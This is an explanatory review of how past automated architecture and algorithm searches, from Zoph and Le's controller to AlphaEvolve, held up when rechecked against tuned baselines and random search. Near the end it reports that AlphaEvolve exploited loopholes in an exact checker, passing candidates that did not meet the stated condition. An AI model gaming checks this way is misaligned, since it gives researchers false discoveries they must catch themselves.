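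Researchers who report a best result should also publish the score of every trial, including failures, abandoned pilot searches and designs that never reached the second stage. Without the full list, readers don't know how many trials were run or how widely the scores varied, so they can't work out how high the best score would be by luck alone.

To test a claim that discoveries scale with compute, a team should retrain the designs that were leading after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 trials, each with several new seeds. If the original scores rose only because of luck, the new scores will be flat. If the new scores also rise, the search found better designs as it used more compute, and the new curve shows how much better.

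## How earlier automated architecture searches held up

Researchers were using programs to design neural networks, a practice called neural architecture search, long before ASI-Arch. Several results from between 2016 and 2021 attracted as much excitement as ASI-Arch did. Other researchers have since had time to check them by tuning the human designs properly, replacing the search with random choice, or trying the new designs in other code.

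### The first searched cell

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes training one network, the controller, to design others. The controller specifies a network one choice at a time, such as the height, width and number of the filters in each layer. The program then builds that network, trains it and measures its accuracy on images kept out of training. That accuracy is the controller's reward, so choices that led to accurate networks become more likely.

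The controller designed 12,800 networks for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and 800 GPUs trained 800 networks at a time. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the search took two weeks. That is about 270,000 GPU-hours, more than 13 times what ASI-Arch used, though on much slower chips. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for the most similar human design, a difference of nine images out of 10,000. Another human design had already reached 3.46%.

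The language result was more impressive. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies to each word to update its memory, as an alternative to the standard LSTM. It could test about 15,000 of some 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, improving on the previous record of 66.0. Some of that gain came from size, since the new model had 54 million parameters and the old one 24 million. With 25 million parameters, the new model reached 64.0, so the gain at similar size was 2.0 points rather than 3.6.

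Zoph and Le also ran two checks that many later papers left out. They compared the controller with random search, and the controller's best cells were clearly better. They then put the new cell into Google's translation system without retuning anything, and it raised the translation score slightly.

### An old cell with better settings

A year later, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested how well a thoroughly tuned LSTM would perform. They used an automatic tuner to set the learning rate, weight decay and several kinds of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. They tuned the searched cell the same way, with the same number of parameters. The table gives perplexities for models with 24 million parameters.

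| Text | Best LSTM | One-layer LSTM | Searched cell (one layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| Wikitext-2 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 69.8 |

Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with different seeds and concluded that a perplexity gap of 1.0 is reliable. By that standard, the searched cell matches a one-layer LSTM on Penn Treebank, which was used to select it, and does worse than a four-layer one. On Wikitext-2 it is well behind. This looks like overfitting to Penn Treebank, though they caution that deeper versions of the searched cell would have to be tested to establish that.

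A third test, on Enwik8, partly fills the gap. The models predicted single characters, both cells had four layers, and the searched cell did worse than the LSTM at both sizes tested. Zoph and Le had found that their cell beat the LSTM at predicting characters, but they had again used Penn Treebank.

The best LSTM in Zoph and Le's comparison had a perplexity of 68.5 with 51 million parameters. Tuning its settings and making a few small changes to the surrounding model lowered this to 58.3 with half as many parameters, an improvement nearly three times as large as the search's headline gain. The searched cell also improved, from 64.0 to 59.7, but by less, because Zoph and Le had already tuned it.

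The tuned LSTM's settings also came from an automated search, which took about 1,500 trials. In this case, using compute to tune an old design achieved more than using it to invent a new one, so the comparison doesn't show that searching with a lot of compute is useless.

### Sharing weights to save compute

Few laboratories could afford 800 GPUs, so researchers looked for ways to avoid training every candidate from scratch. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, introduced the method that caught on, now usually called weight sharing. Their program, ENAS, builds one large network that contains every candidate as a route through it. Candidates that use the same connection share its parameters. The program alternates between training these shared parameters and training a controller to pick good routes. At the end, it retrains only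 the best candidate from scratch.

One GPU could finish such a search in under 16 hours, while an earlier search for image networks took 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours. DARTS, another popular method, also shares parameters but has no controller. It starts with a weighted mixture of all possible operations at each connection, adjusts the weights during training, and then keeps the operation with the largest weight.

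Weight sharing made it possible to compare searches that used very different amounts of compute. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) collected CIFAR-10 results for networks of roughly similar size and added their own.

| Search | GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| NASNet-A (controller) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
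| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search in the original DARTS comparison | 4 | 3.29% |

The search that produced AmoebaNet-B used about 300 times as much compute as DARTS, and the resulting network made 23 fewer mistakes on 10,000 images. The searches covered different sets of designs and ran on different hardware, so these results don't form a proper scaling curve, but they suggest that returns to compute were very small by then, at least on this benchmark.

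### Random choice as a rival

The two better random searches in the table are Li and Talwalkar's. The early-stopping version trains many random designs briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. The weight-sharing version trains a shared network on random designs, uses it to score thousands more, and retrains the best.

Earlier papers had tried very few designs in their random searches. The ENAS comparison used one random design, and the DARTS comparison on Penn Treebank used eight, the best of which had a perplexity of 59.4. With early stopping, Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300 designs in the two GPU-days that DARTS had used, and the best reached 56.4. Random search with weight sharing reached 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 published for DARTS.

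The last of these results was partly luck. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search with other seeds, it reached only 56.5, while DARTS scored 55.9 in a rerun. On CIFAR-10, six runs of random search with weight sharing averaged 2.92% error, so DARTS probably did have an advantage there, but only of about a seventh of a percentage point, far less than the original comparison had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

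Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even simpler test. They ran each search method ten times with different seeds and compared the ten resulting designs with ten drawn at random, without any selection.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.9 | 96.8% |
| DARTS | 60.6 | 96.6% |
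| NAO | 62.0 | 96.9% |
| Random choice | 60.1 | 96.5% |

On Penn Treebank, choosing architectures at random worked about as well as ENAS and DARTS, and better than NAO, which learns to predict which designs will score well. On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO beat random choice by a statistically significant margin, but one of less than half a percentage point.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to weight sharing. They trained all 32 members of a small family of recurrent cells separately, ten times each, to find their true ranking, then ranked the same cells using shared parameters. On average the two rankings were uncorrelated, so a controller trained on the shared-parameter scores was learning from noise. For image networks the correlation was positive but weak.

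### Why random designs did so well

Every search has a search space, the set of designs it can propose. In the DARTS space, people had already decided how to stack the cells, how many connections each cell has, and which eight operations a connection can use. They took all of these choices from networks known to work. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) points out that random search did well on a space already known to contain good designs.

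Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, found that designs in such a search space differ little in accuracy. They trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Retraining a design with a new seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to reverse the order of about a quarter of all pairs. When they replaced the operations with a deliberately poor set, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the quality evidently came from the overall layout, which was not part of the search.

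They also tested eight search methods on five image datasets, with eight searches and eight random designs in each case. The relative improvement is

100 × (search accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

The searches beat the average random design in 27 of the 40 comparisons, and the median improvement was 0.24%. They beat it in seven of eight comparisons on CIFAR-10, where developers had tuned their methods, and in 20 of 32 on the other four datasets. Searching therefore had a small benefit, which was less dependable on data the developers hadn't used.

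The training procedure mattered much more than the search. Adding the tricks from recent papers, such as longer training and more varied distortions of the images, raised the accuracy of random designs by over three points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. When a paper introduced a new search method and a new training procedure together, the procedure's gain could easily have been credited to the search.

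Searches did better when good designs were harder to find by chance. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) looked for small networks that label every pixel of an image. It compared 20 designs from a trained controller with 20 random ones, and the controller's designs scored reliably higher, both in the search's short training runs and in longer ones.

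Yu and colleagues offer another example, though it is weaker than it first appears. NAS-Bench-101 is a public table with the accuracy of 423,624 image networks that its makers trained in advance. When ENAS and NAO used this table instead of shared parameters, their chance of beating random choice rose to 90% and 92%. The figures match the formula

(1 − r/N)^10

where N is the number of networks in the table and r is the rank of the best one found in ten searches. This is the chance that ten random picks all miss the better networks. But a search looks at many networks before it chooses one. NAO's best find ranked 3,543rd, which is typical of the best of about 120 random picks, or 12 per search. If each search looked up more than 12 networks, as such searches normally do, random search with the same number of look-ups would probably have found a better one.

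This history matters for ASI-Arch even though ASI-Arch has no fixed menu of operations. Its language models and its store of ideas both draw on published research, so even a proposal made without feedback starts from human knowledge. The 2026 tests of simple sampling from language models gave results much like those of the older tests of random search.

### EfficientNet and the retrained ResNets

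EfficientNet is probably the best-known success of architecture search. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used a search only to find a small network, EfficientNet-B0. The search maximised

accuracy × (operations / target)^(−0.07)

so a design lost a little credit if it needed more arithmetic operations than the target of 400 million. To make larger networks, Tan and Le multiplied the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15 at each step, which roughly doubles the number of operations. They chose those three numbers by testing a few combinations on the small network.

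EfficientNet-B7, the largest version, correctly classified 84.3% of the images on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object. That equalled the best existing network with less than an eighth of the parameters. EfficientNet-B4 scored 83.0%, while ResNet-50, a version of the standard human design from 2015, scored 76.3% with a similar number of operations.

However, ResNet-50's score came from an old training procedure. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the architecture but trained it with a newer optimizer, stronger image distortions and up to 600 passes through the data. Its score rose to 80.4%. Random variation between runs can't explain the improvement, because scores from 100 runs of a shorter version of the procedure had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. The gap to EfficientNet-B4 shrank from 6.7 points to about 2.5, so well over half of the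 original gap was due to training.

A gap remains when the models are compared by operations or parameters. When Wightman and colleagues trained both families with their procedure, EfficientNet-B0 scored 77.0% with 5.3 million parameters, while ResNet-18 scored 71.5% with 11.7 million. ResNets do better when the models are compared by speed. In the same group's tests, ResNet-152 processed images about twice as fast as EfficientNet-B4, and with slightly adjusted training it reached 82.4%, half a point below B4's best.

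In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) also changed how they scaled ResNets. Barret Zoph, a co-author, had also co-written the 2016 paper on the controller. They first raised a 200-layer ResNet's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% by changing only its training, then to 83.4% with two small, already common changes to its architecture. They then built ResNets of various sizes that were about as accurate as EfficientNets and trained 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's TPU chips. One of these matched EfficientNet-B6's accuracy of 84.0%. It had nearly four times as many parameters and needed 1.8 times as many operations, but it was 2.7 times as fast and used less than half the memory.

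A network with fewer operations can be slower because modern chips spend much of their time moving data, and EfficientNet's layers move a lot of data for each calculation. Tan and Le designed their search to count operations because they weren't targeting a particular chip. The search succeeded by that measure, but operation count was a poor guide to speed on the hardware most people used. ASI-Arch's finalists, which trained more slowly than DeltaNet, raise a similar concern.

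The rule for enlarging EfficientNets also had a problem. Bello and colleagues found that wider ResNets worked better after 10 passes through the training data, but deeper ones worked better after 350. They also found that image resolution should grow more slowly than Tan and Le had recommended. With that change, EfficientNets became faster at the same accuracy, though they were still slower than the new ResNets. Rules based on small networks or short training runs had missed both effects.

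Training every design in the same way can still favour one of them. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small Transformer for images, under two training procedures. ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S by 0.3 points under the procedure they had tuned for ResNet-50, but lost by 1.2 points under DeiT-S's own. ASI-Arch trained every model with the same learning rate, which may also have favoured some designs over others.

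### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), Google researchers So, Liang and Le also used evolutionary search to improve the Transformer. They started from the standard design and tested candidates on English-to-German translation. The best candidate matched the quality of a large standard Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters.

That advantage did not carry over well. Narang, Chung and colleagues, also mostly at Google, tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in a shared codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement, and the Evolved Transformer was no clear exception. Most of those that did help were either minor or developed in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer also fell behind the standard one in the largest models that Tay and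 colleagues tested.

Primer came out later in 2021, so Narang and colleagues could not include it. So and several colleagues let this search rewrite the basic operations of a Transformer program, which made it an early search over code. It produced two main changes. One adds a small convolution to the attention mechanism, and the other squares the output of the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

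max(0, x)²

"Primer: Searching for Efficient Transformers for Language Modeling" reported that, at 500 million parameters, Primer could reach the same loss as a standard Transformer with about a quarter of the training compute.

Some current models use squared ReLU, Primer's best-known idea. Nvidia adopted it for its Nemotron-4 language models in 2024 and kept it in later Nemotron families, and the record-setting code in the contest that made Muon famous also uses it. But most large open models with public designs, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use SwiGLU, a gated function that a person designed. Many leading companies don't publish their architectures. Squared ReLU therefore remains one good option among several. Its use in real models suggests that it works at scale, but doesn't confirm a fourfold saving, because modern models differ from Primer's baseline in many other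 ways.

### The case in defence of architecture search

Some designs found through architecture search did go into real products. MobileNetV3, a small image network that Google developed partly through search in 2019, became a common choice for phones, and EfficientNets were also widely used. A network on a phone has a strict limit on time or energy, and a person would struggle to balance accuracy against that limit by hand for every new chip. Search suits this work even if it rarely finds a new principle.

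*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) tested searches under such conditions. Its random baseline trained 15 to 30 randomly drawn networks, all with running times within a millisecond of a target. This took about as much compute as one run of the search. After tests on a series of larger and harder search spaces, the paper concludes that weight sharing can be substantially better than random search on some large, realistic tasks. The findings of Yu and colleagues may therefore not apply to every form of weight sharing or every search space.

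The criticism also improved the field's methods. With NAS-Bench-101, a researcher can repeat a search hundreds of times on an ordinary computer, because looking up a network's accuracy takes almost no compute. Random search has also become a routine comparison. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), for example, includes a version of its system that draws designs uniformly at random.

The defenders' most important argument is that if a narrow set of options limited the old searches, a language model that can write any code might find much larger improvements. ASI-Arch does have a wider range of possible designs, but not every search with a language model is open-ended. *PhaseNAS* (2025) lets its language models choose only from predefined groups of components. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, a language model defines the options itself, with 10 to 20 slots and four to eight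 options for each. That gives between a million and 10¹⁸ combinations, but the system evaluates at most 160 of them.

An open-ended search also needs a different baseline from the old random search, because the language model's prior knowledge could account for all of any advantage over random combinations of operations. The fairer baseline is the same language model working without access to its earlier results.

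### How far these cases serve as a base rate

| Claim | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A searched cell beat the best recurrent language models by 3.6 points of perplexity (2016) | Melis and colleagues tuned LSTMs of the same size | The LSTM was 1.4 points better on the original text and 3.9 better on Wikitext-2 |
| ENAS and DARTS found strong designs with little compute (2018) | Li and Talwalkar and Yu and colleagues tried random choice in the same spaces | Roughly equal on language, with a small lead for most searches on images |
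| Eight fast methods found better image networks (2018–2019) | Yang and colleagues compared them with average random designs on five datasets | Ahead in 27 of 40 comparisons, with a median gain of 0.24% |
| EfficientNet-B4 beat ResNet-50 by 6.7 points with similar operations (2019) | Wightman and colleagues and Bello and colleagues retrained ResNets | The lead fell to about 2.5 points, and ResNets were faster at similar accuracy |
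| The Evolved Transformer needed 37.6% fewer parameters (2019) | Narang and colleagues used shared code, and Tay and colleagues tested larger models | No clear gain in shared code, and worse at the largest size |
| Primer cut training compute by up to three quarters (2021) | Adoption in later models | Squared ReLU is in some current models, but the full saving is unconfirmed |

Other researchers directly retested three of the designs in these rows: the recurrent cell, EfficientNet and the Evolved Transformer. None kept its full advantage. That is a poor record, but the sample is tiny. Even if the three were drawn at random from all searched designs, there would still be a 5% chance of this result if as many as 63% of those designs kept their full advantage.

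The cases aren't a random sample, either, because researchers check famous results more often than obscure ones. A famous result is more likely to have had a lucky score or a weak baseline. Google researchers made most of the claims and ran several of the checks, and the same few benchmarks recur. These biases could make the field's record look worse than it is, although obscure papers may have had weaker controls than the famous ones.

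These cases show why gains shrink more clearly than how often they do. In the two cases with the clearest measurements, the largest correction came from training the older design properly, which removed well over half of EfficientNet's lead and all of the recurrent cell's. ASI-Arch's comparison has the same weakness, because nobody has tuned its baselines separately. Without other information, it is reasonable to expect a substantial part of its finalists' lead to disappear once somebody does.

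The older searches are less informative about the number of discoveries, because researchers usually reported the single best design rather than a running total. Zoph and Le's 12,800 image networks must have included many that beat some fixed baseline, and a plot of their number against compute might well have been a straight line. But that plot would not have shown that an LSTM with better settings would soon outperform the cell found by search.

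## How earlier automated algorithm searches held up

Researchers have also used automated search to find things other than architectures. From 2017 to 2023, Google researchers searched for better ways to train networks and judged most candidates by short training runs, as ASI-Arch does. Researchers have also searched for mathematical objects and algorithms, where a computer can check exactly whether a candidate works. Comparing these two kinds of search helps separate the problems of automated search from the problems of small, noisy tests.

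### Swish and the language models that use it

Between its layers, a network passes its numbers through an activation function, a simple curve without which many layers could do no more than one. The standard choice in 2017 was ReLU. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le had a program combine basic operations into new functions and train a small image network with each. The winner was Swish:

x · sigmoid(βx)

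Here β is a constant or a number the network learns. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) reports that Swish consistently beat ReLU in larger networks, even though the team kept the settings that people had chosen for ReLU. Because those settings favoured the baseline, the result was more trustworthy than those of the ASI-Arch experiments, where shared settings favoured the new designs.

But the most widely used version of Swish, with β = 1, wasn't new. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits it to Elfwing and colleagues, who had published it earlier as SiLU. It is also very close to GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. This version would therefore belong in a count of functions that beat ReLU but not in a count of new functions.

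That version is inside most large open language models, as part of the SwiGLU unit. SwiGLU computes two sets of numbers from its input, passes one through Swish, and multiplies the two together. Noam Shazeer, who designed it, compared several options in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Replacing ReLU with Swish in an ordinary Transformer didn't help: the final loss was 1.683 with Swish and 1.677 with ReLU. Adding the multiplication lowered the loss to 1.636 with Swish, 1.645 with ReLU and 1.633 with GELU. More than three quarters of SwiGLU's gain came from the multiplication, which a person had added. Swish is still used, but several similar curves would have done nearly as well.

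### AutoAugment and a search over two numbers

Image networks learn better when researchers distort the training pictures, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. In 2018, Cubuk and colleagues at Google built AutoAugment to search a space of about 3 × 10³² policies, each specifying which distortions to apply, how often and how strongly. For CIFAR-10, it tested about 15,000 policies by training a small network on 4,000 images, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. The policy it found for ImageNet raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%.

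A year later, Cubuk and several of the same colleagues replaced the search with a much simpler one. Their method, RandAugment, picks distortions at random and has just two settings, the number of distortions per image and their strength. Trying a few values of each was enough to reach the same 77.6% with ResNet-50. With the larger EfficientNet-B7, RandAugment scored 85.0% and AutoAugment 84.4%. In 2021, Müller and Hutter's TrivialAugment did about as well with one random distortion of random strength per image and no search at all.

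AutoAugment's policy beat its model baseline, and the gain carried over to large networks, but the search turned out to be unnecessary. Cubuk and colleagues also found that the original search had fallen short on bigger networks because the best augmentation strength increases with the size of the network and the amount of training data. A policy chosen on a small network with 4,000 images will therefore tend to be too weak for a large one.

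### From AutoML-Zero to Lion

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, searched for whole learning algorithms. It started with empty programs and used evolution to build them up from basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with known techniques such as adding noise to the inputs. On simplified two-class image problems, the best program was right about 84% of the time, compared with about 82% for a simple hand-designed network. These programs could not seriously compete with full-sized networks, and the project's main lasting contribution was its search method.

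Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, applied a similar method to a single component, the optimizer. They started from AdamW instead of an empty program, and each mutation added, deleted or altered one line. Most trials took less than 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole search used about 3,000 chip-days. After some simplification by hand, the result was Lion:

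u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here w is a parameter, g is its gradient (how the loss changes with w), m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The sign function keeps only the direction of the change, so apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by the same amount at each step. Lion stores one running average per parameter, while AdamW stores two.

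Chen and colleagues needed an evolutionary search to find Lion. They also tried more than two million random programs, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW. The evolutionary search found a program that beat AdamW even when they tuned AdamW's constants with four times as much compute. Random choice did well in the older architecture searches because people had filled the search space with good designs. Good programs are much rarer among arbitrary sequences of mathematical operations, so the search method mattered more.

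However, running the search for longer often made its programs worse on larger tasks. Chen and colleagues checked the leading programs on a task about 500 times larger than the one used in the search. In one run, the score on the larger task started to fall after 15% of the search, while the score on the small task kept rising. Half of the 50 runs they examined peaked early on the larger task. A plot of the small-task scores against compute would have shown steady progress. So the researchers retested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and dropped any that no longer beat the baseline.

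### Lion's claimed savings

The paper reports that, in the best cases, Lion cut training compute by a factor of 5 for image classifiers, 2.3 for image generators and 2 for language models. For the image model ViT-B/16, Lion's accuracy lead over AdamW fell from 1.96 percentage points with plain training to 0.65 points with strong image distortions, which good training procedures normally include.

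The twofold saving for language models came from a 731-million-parameter model trained on a collection of books. Chen and colleagues also trained models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on text from a much larger dataset, and found no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, another standard optimizer. The models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on benchmarks, but their lead on text-generation tasks shrank from 1.0 to 0.6 points as the models grew. Chen and colleagues call perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. So the test most relevant to today's language models already showed little or no gain in 2023.

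In later comparisons, Zhao and colleagues found that Lion and Adam performed about equally well (*Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models*, 2024), and Wen and colleagues found Lion slower than a well-tuned AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that optimizers found by search need especially careful testing across model sizes.

Lion still did better than its predecessors. An automated search produced PowerSign and AddSign in 2017, and when Chen and colleagues trained two image models with them, accuracy was 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than with AdamW. Google has used Lion in a model for search advertising, and MosaicML trained its MPT-7B language model with it, partly to save memory. The memory saving follows from Lion's formula, so it's the same at every scale.

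### Searches with exact answers

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) by the standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 49. A proposed improvement is a list of products and a recipe for adding them up, so a computer can expand it and check that it gives the right answer for every possible pair of matrices. The result of this check doesn't depend on a random seed, and a method that passes will remain correct.

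Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for matrix multiplication methods as a game. Each move added one multiplication, and the player tried to finish in as few moves as possible. For 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications that works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For 5 × 5 matrices in the same arithmetic, it reduced the record from 98 multiplications to 96.

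AlphaTensor's 5 × 5 result was correct, but its record lasted a few days. Kauers and Moosbauer rearranged AlphaTensor's solution until one multiplication became unnecessary, and published a method with 95 multiplications. They then turned the rearranging into a general technique, in which a program with no neural network makes small random changes to a known method and checks for products it can merge. In 2025, Moosbauer and Poole used a version of this technique to reach 93 in every number system.

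FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023, had a language model write short programs that build mathematical objects. Its best-known find is a cap set, a set of points on a grid with three values per coordinate where no three points lie on a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. A computer can verify it in a moment by checking about 131,000 pairs of points. Only four of 140 runs found it. At that rate, a team would need about 24 runs for an even chance of finding it.

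Another FunSearch result has held up less well. The system wrote rules for packing items into bins as they arrive, and these rules used fewer bins than standard ones on the test problems. In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), Sim, Renau and Hart tested rules of this kind on a wider range of problems and found that most of them generalised poorly compared with simple existing rules. Although the number of bins a rule uses on a given problem can be counted exactly, whether it will work well on new problems is still a statistical question, as it is for an optimizer.

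### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the successor to FunSearch and can rewrite whole programs of several hundred lines. Its most famous result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this a historic breakthrough, because the record for general number systems had been 49 since 1969.

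Critics soon pointed to older methods that use as few multiplications or fewer. Shmuel Winograd published one in 1968 that needs 48, and Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. Both methods require that ab = ba, which is true of ordinary numbers, so Waksman's method is the one to use for multiplying a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers with the fewest multiplications.

The rule fails for matrices, which matters when multiplying large ones. To multiply two large matrices with a 4 × 4 method, a program divides each into 16 blocks, treats the blocks as if they were numbers, and repeats the process inside each block. Because the blocks are themselves matrices, the order of multiplication matters, and Winograd's and Waksman's methods give wrong answers. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, and the right baseline for that purpose was 49 multiplications.

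AlphaEvolve's method was further limited by its use of the imaginary unit i, which meant that even multiplying matrices of real numbers required multiplying complex numbers, which takes longer. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon removed this limit in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* by converting the method into an equivalent one that uses only fractions.

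| Method | Multiplications | Number systems | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, used twice (1969) | 49 | All | Yes |
| Winograd (1968) | 48 | Any where ab = ba | No |
| Waksman (1970) | 46 | Any where ab = ba and division by 2 is possible | No |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Only those where 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers, and real numbers treated as complex | Yes |
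| Dumas and colleagues (2025) | 48 | Any where division by 2 is possible, including fractions and real numbers | Yes |

It is less clear who found the first 48-multiplication method that works on blocks. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve, but Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that a similar result was announced earlier.

Counting multiplications also leaves out the additions. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a forum post, puts these at 1,264 before any simplification. In October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, got the additions and other minor operations down to 204. For large matrices with n rows, the total number of operations is then roughly

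7.38 × n^2.7925

The best comparable version of Strassen's method takes about 5.73 × n^2.8074 operations, where n is the number of rows. The new method has a smaller exponent but a larger constant, so it needs fewer operations only when n is above about 24 million. Both methods have faster variants that first convert the matrices into another form. In these variants, the constant is 5.67 for the new method and 5 for Strassen's, and the crossover comes at about 4,500 rows, or later if the operations used for conversion are counted. The discovery is exact and permanent, but its practical value is still small and depends on work people did afterwards.

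### The 67-problem study

In 2025, two DeepMind researchers and two university mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports their failures as well as their successes, which few papers on automated search do. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short of it for eight. Some of the matches could not have been improvements, because the list included problems that mathematicians had already solved.

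In most of these experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote search programs rather than writing solutions directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution so far. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates with little compute. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have needed a few months to obtain any one of the results.

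Some of the improvements were tiny. In a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, the team wanted the smallest possible set in three dimensions over a number system with p elements. The best earlier construction had a size of

p³/4 + 7p²/8 + a term of order p

For certain values of p, AlphaEvolve's construction keeps the first two terms and removes the last. When p is around 1,000, this changes the size by about one part in 100,000, but it still counts as one improved problem.

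People gave AlphaEvolve more than problem statements. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on Nikodym sets, where the aim is to leave out as many points as possible from a plane of q² points while keeping a certain pattern of lines. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, but not how. It immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched the known result. For q around 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the hint raised the number of omitted points from about 92,000 to a million.

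Georgiev and colleagues also say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They give no figures for this, and the Nikodym hint is one experiment. But Gideoni and colleagues' rewritten formula for the uncertainty inequality had a similarly large effect, so the evidence that expert framing matters comes from more than one team.

Even an exact checker can measure the wrong thing. In some of the experiments, AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the checker. For instance, if a function was supposed to be positive everywhere but the checker tested it only at certain points, a candidate could pass and still not be positive between those points. The researchers had to find and fix such gaps themselves. Running the test again with new seeds would never expose this kind of false discovery, because it would pass every time.

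### Records that have fallen since

Several of AlphaEvolve's records did not last long, and some of the systems that broke them were much cheaper. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It set new records for packing 32 circles into a square and for spreading points evenly. On circle packing, it beat AlphaEvolve even with a small open-weight model, at about a tenth of the cost of using leading closed models. It did clearly worse than AlphaEvolve on two autocorrelation problems, which concern how evenly a function can overlap with a copy of itself. In January 2026, TTT-Discover, which keeps training its language model during the search, improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for one such problem.

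Berthold and colleagues, in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (2026), tested two general-purpose optimization programs that don't use language models on some of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems. Both programs reproduced the best known solutions and improved on several. Some of the records that AlphaEvolve beat were evidently weak baselines, because nobody had applied good standard tools to those problems. In the tests by Gideoni and colleagues, simple sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of nine problems.

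AlphaEvolve kept a large lead on one of those nine, the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record, while the simple searches reached at most 438. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that language models tend to build an answer from scratch on this problem instead of extending known constructions. The 48-multiplication record also still stood in October 2026 for number systems in which 1 + 1 is not 0.

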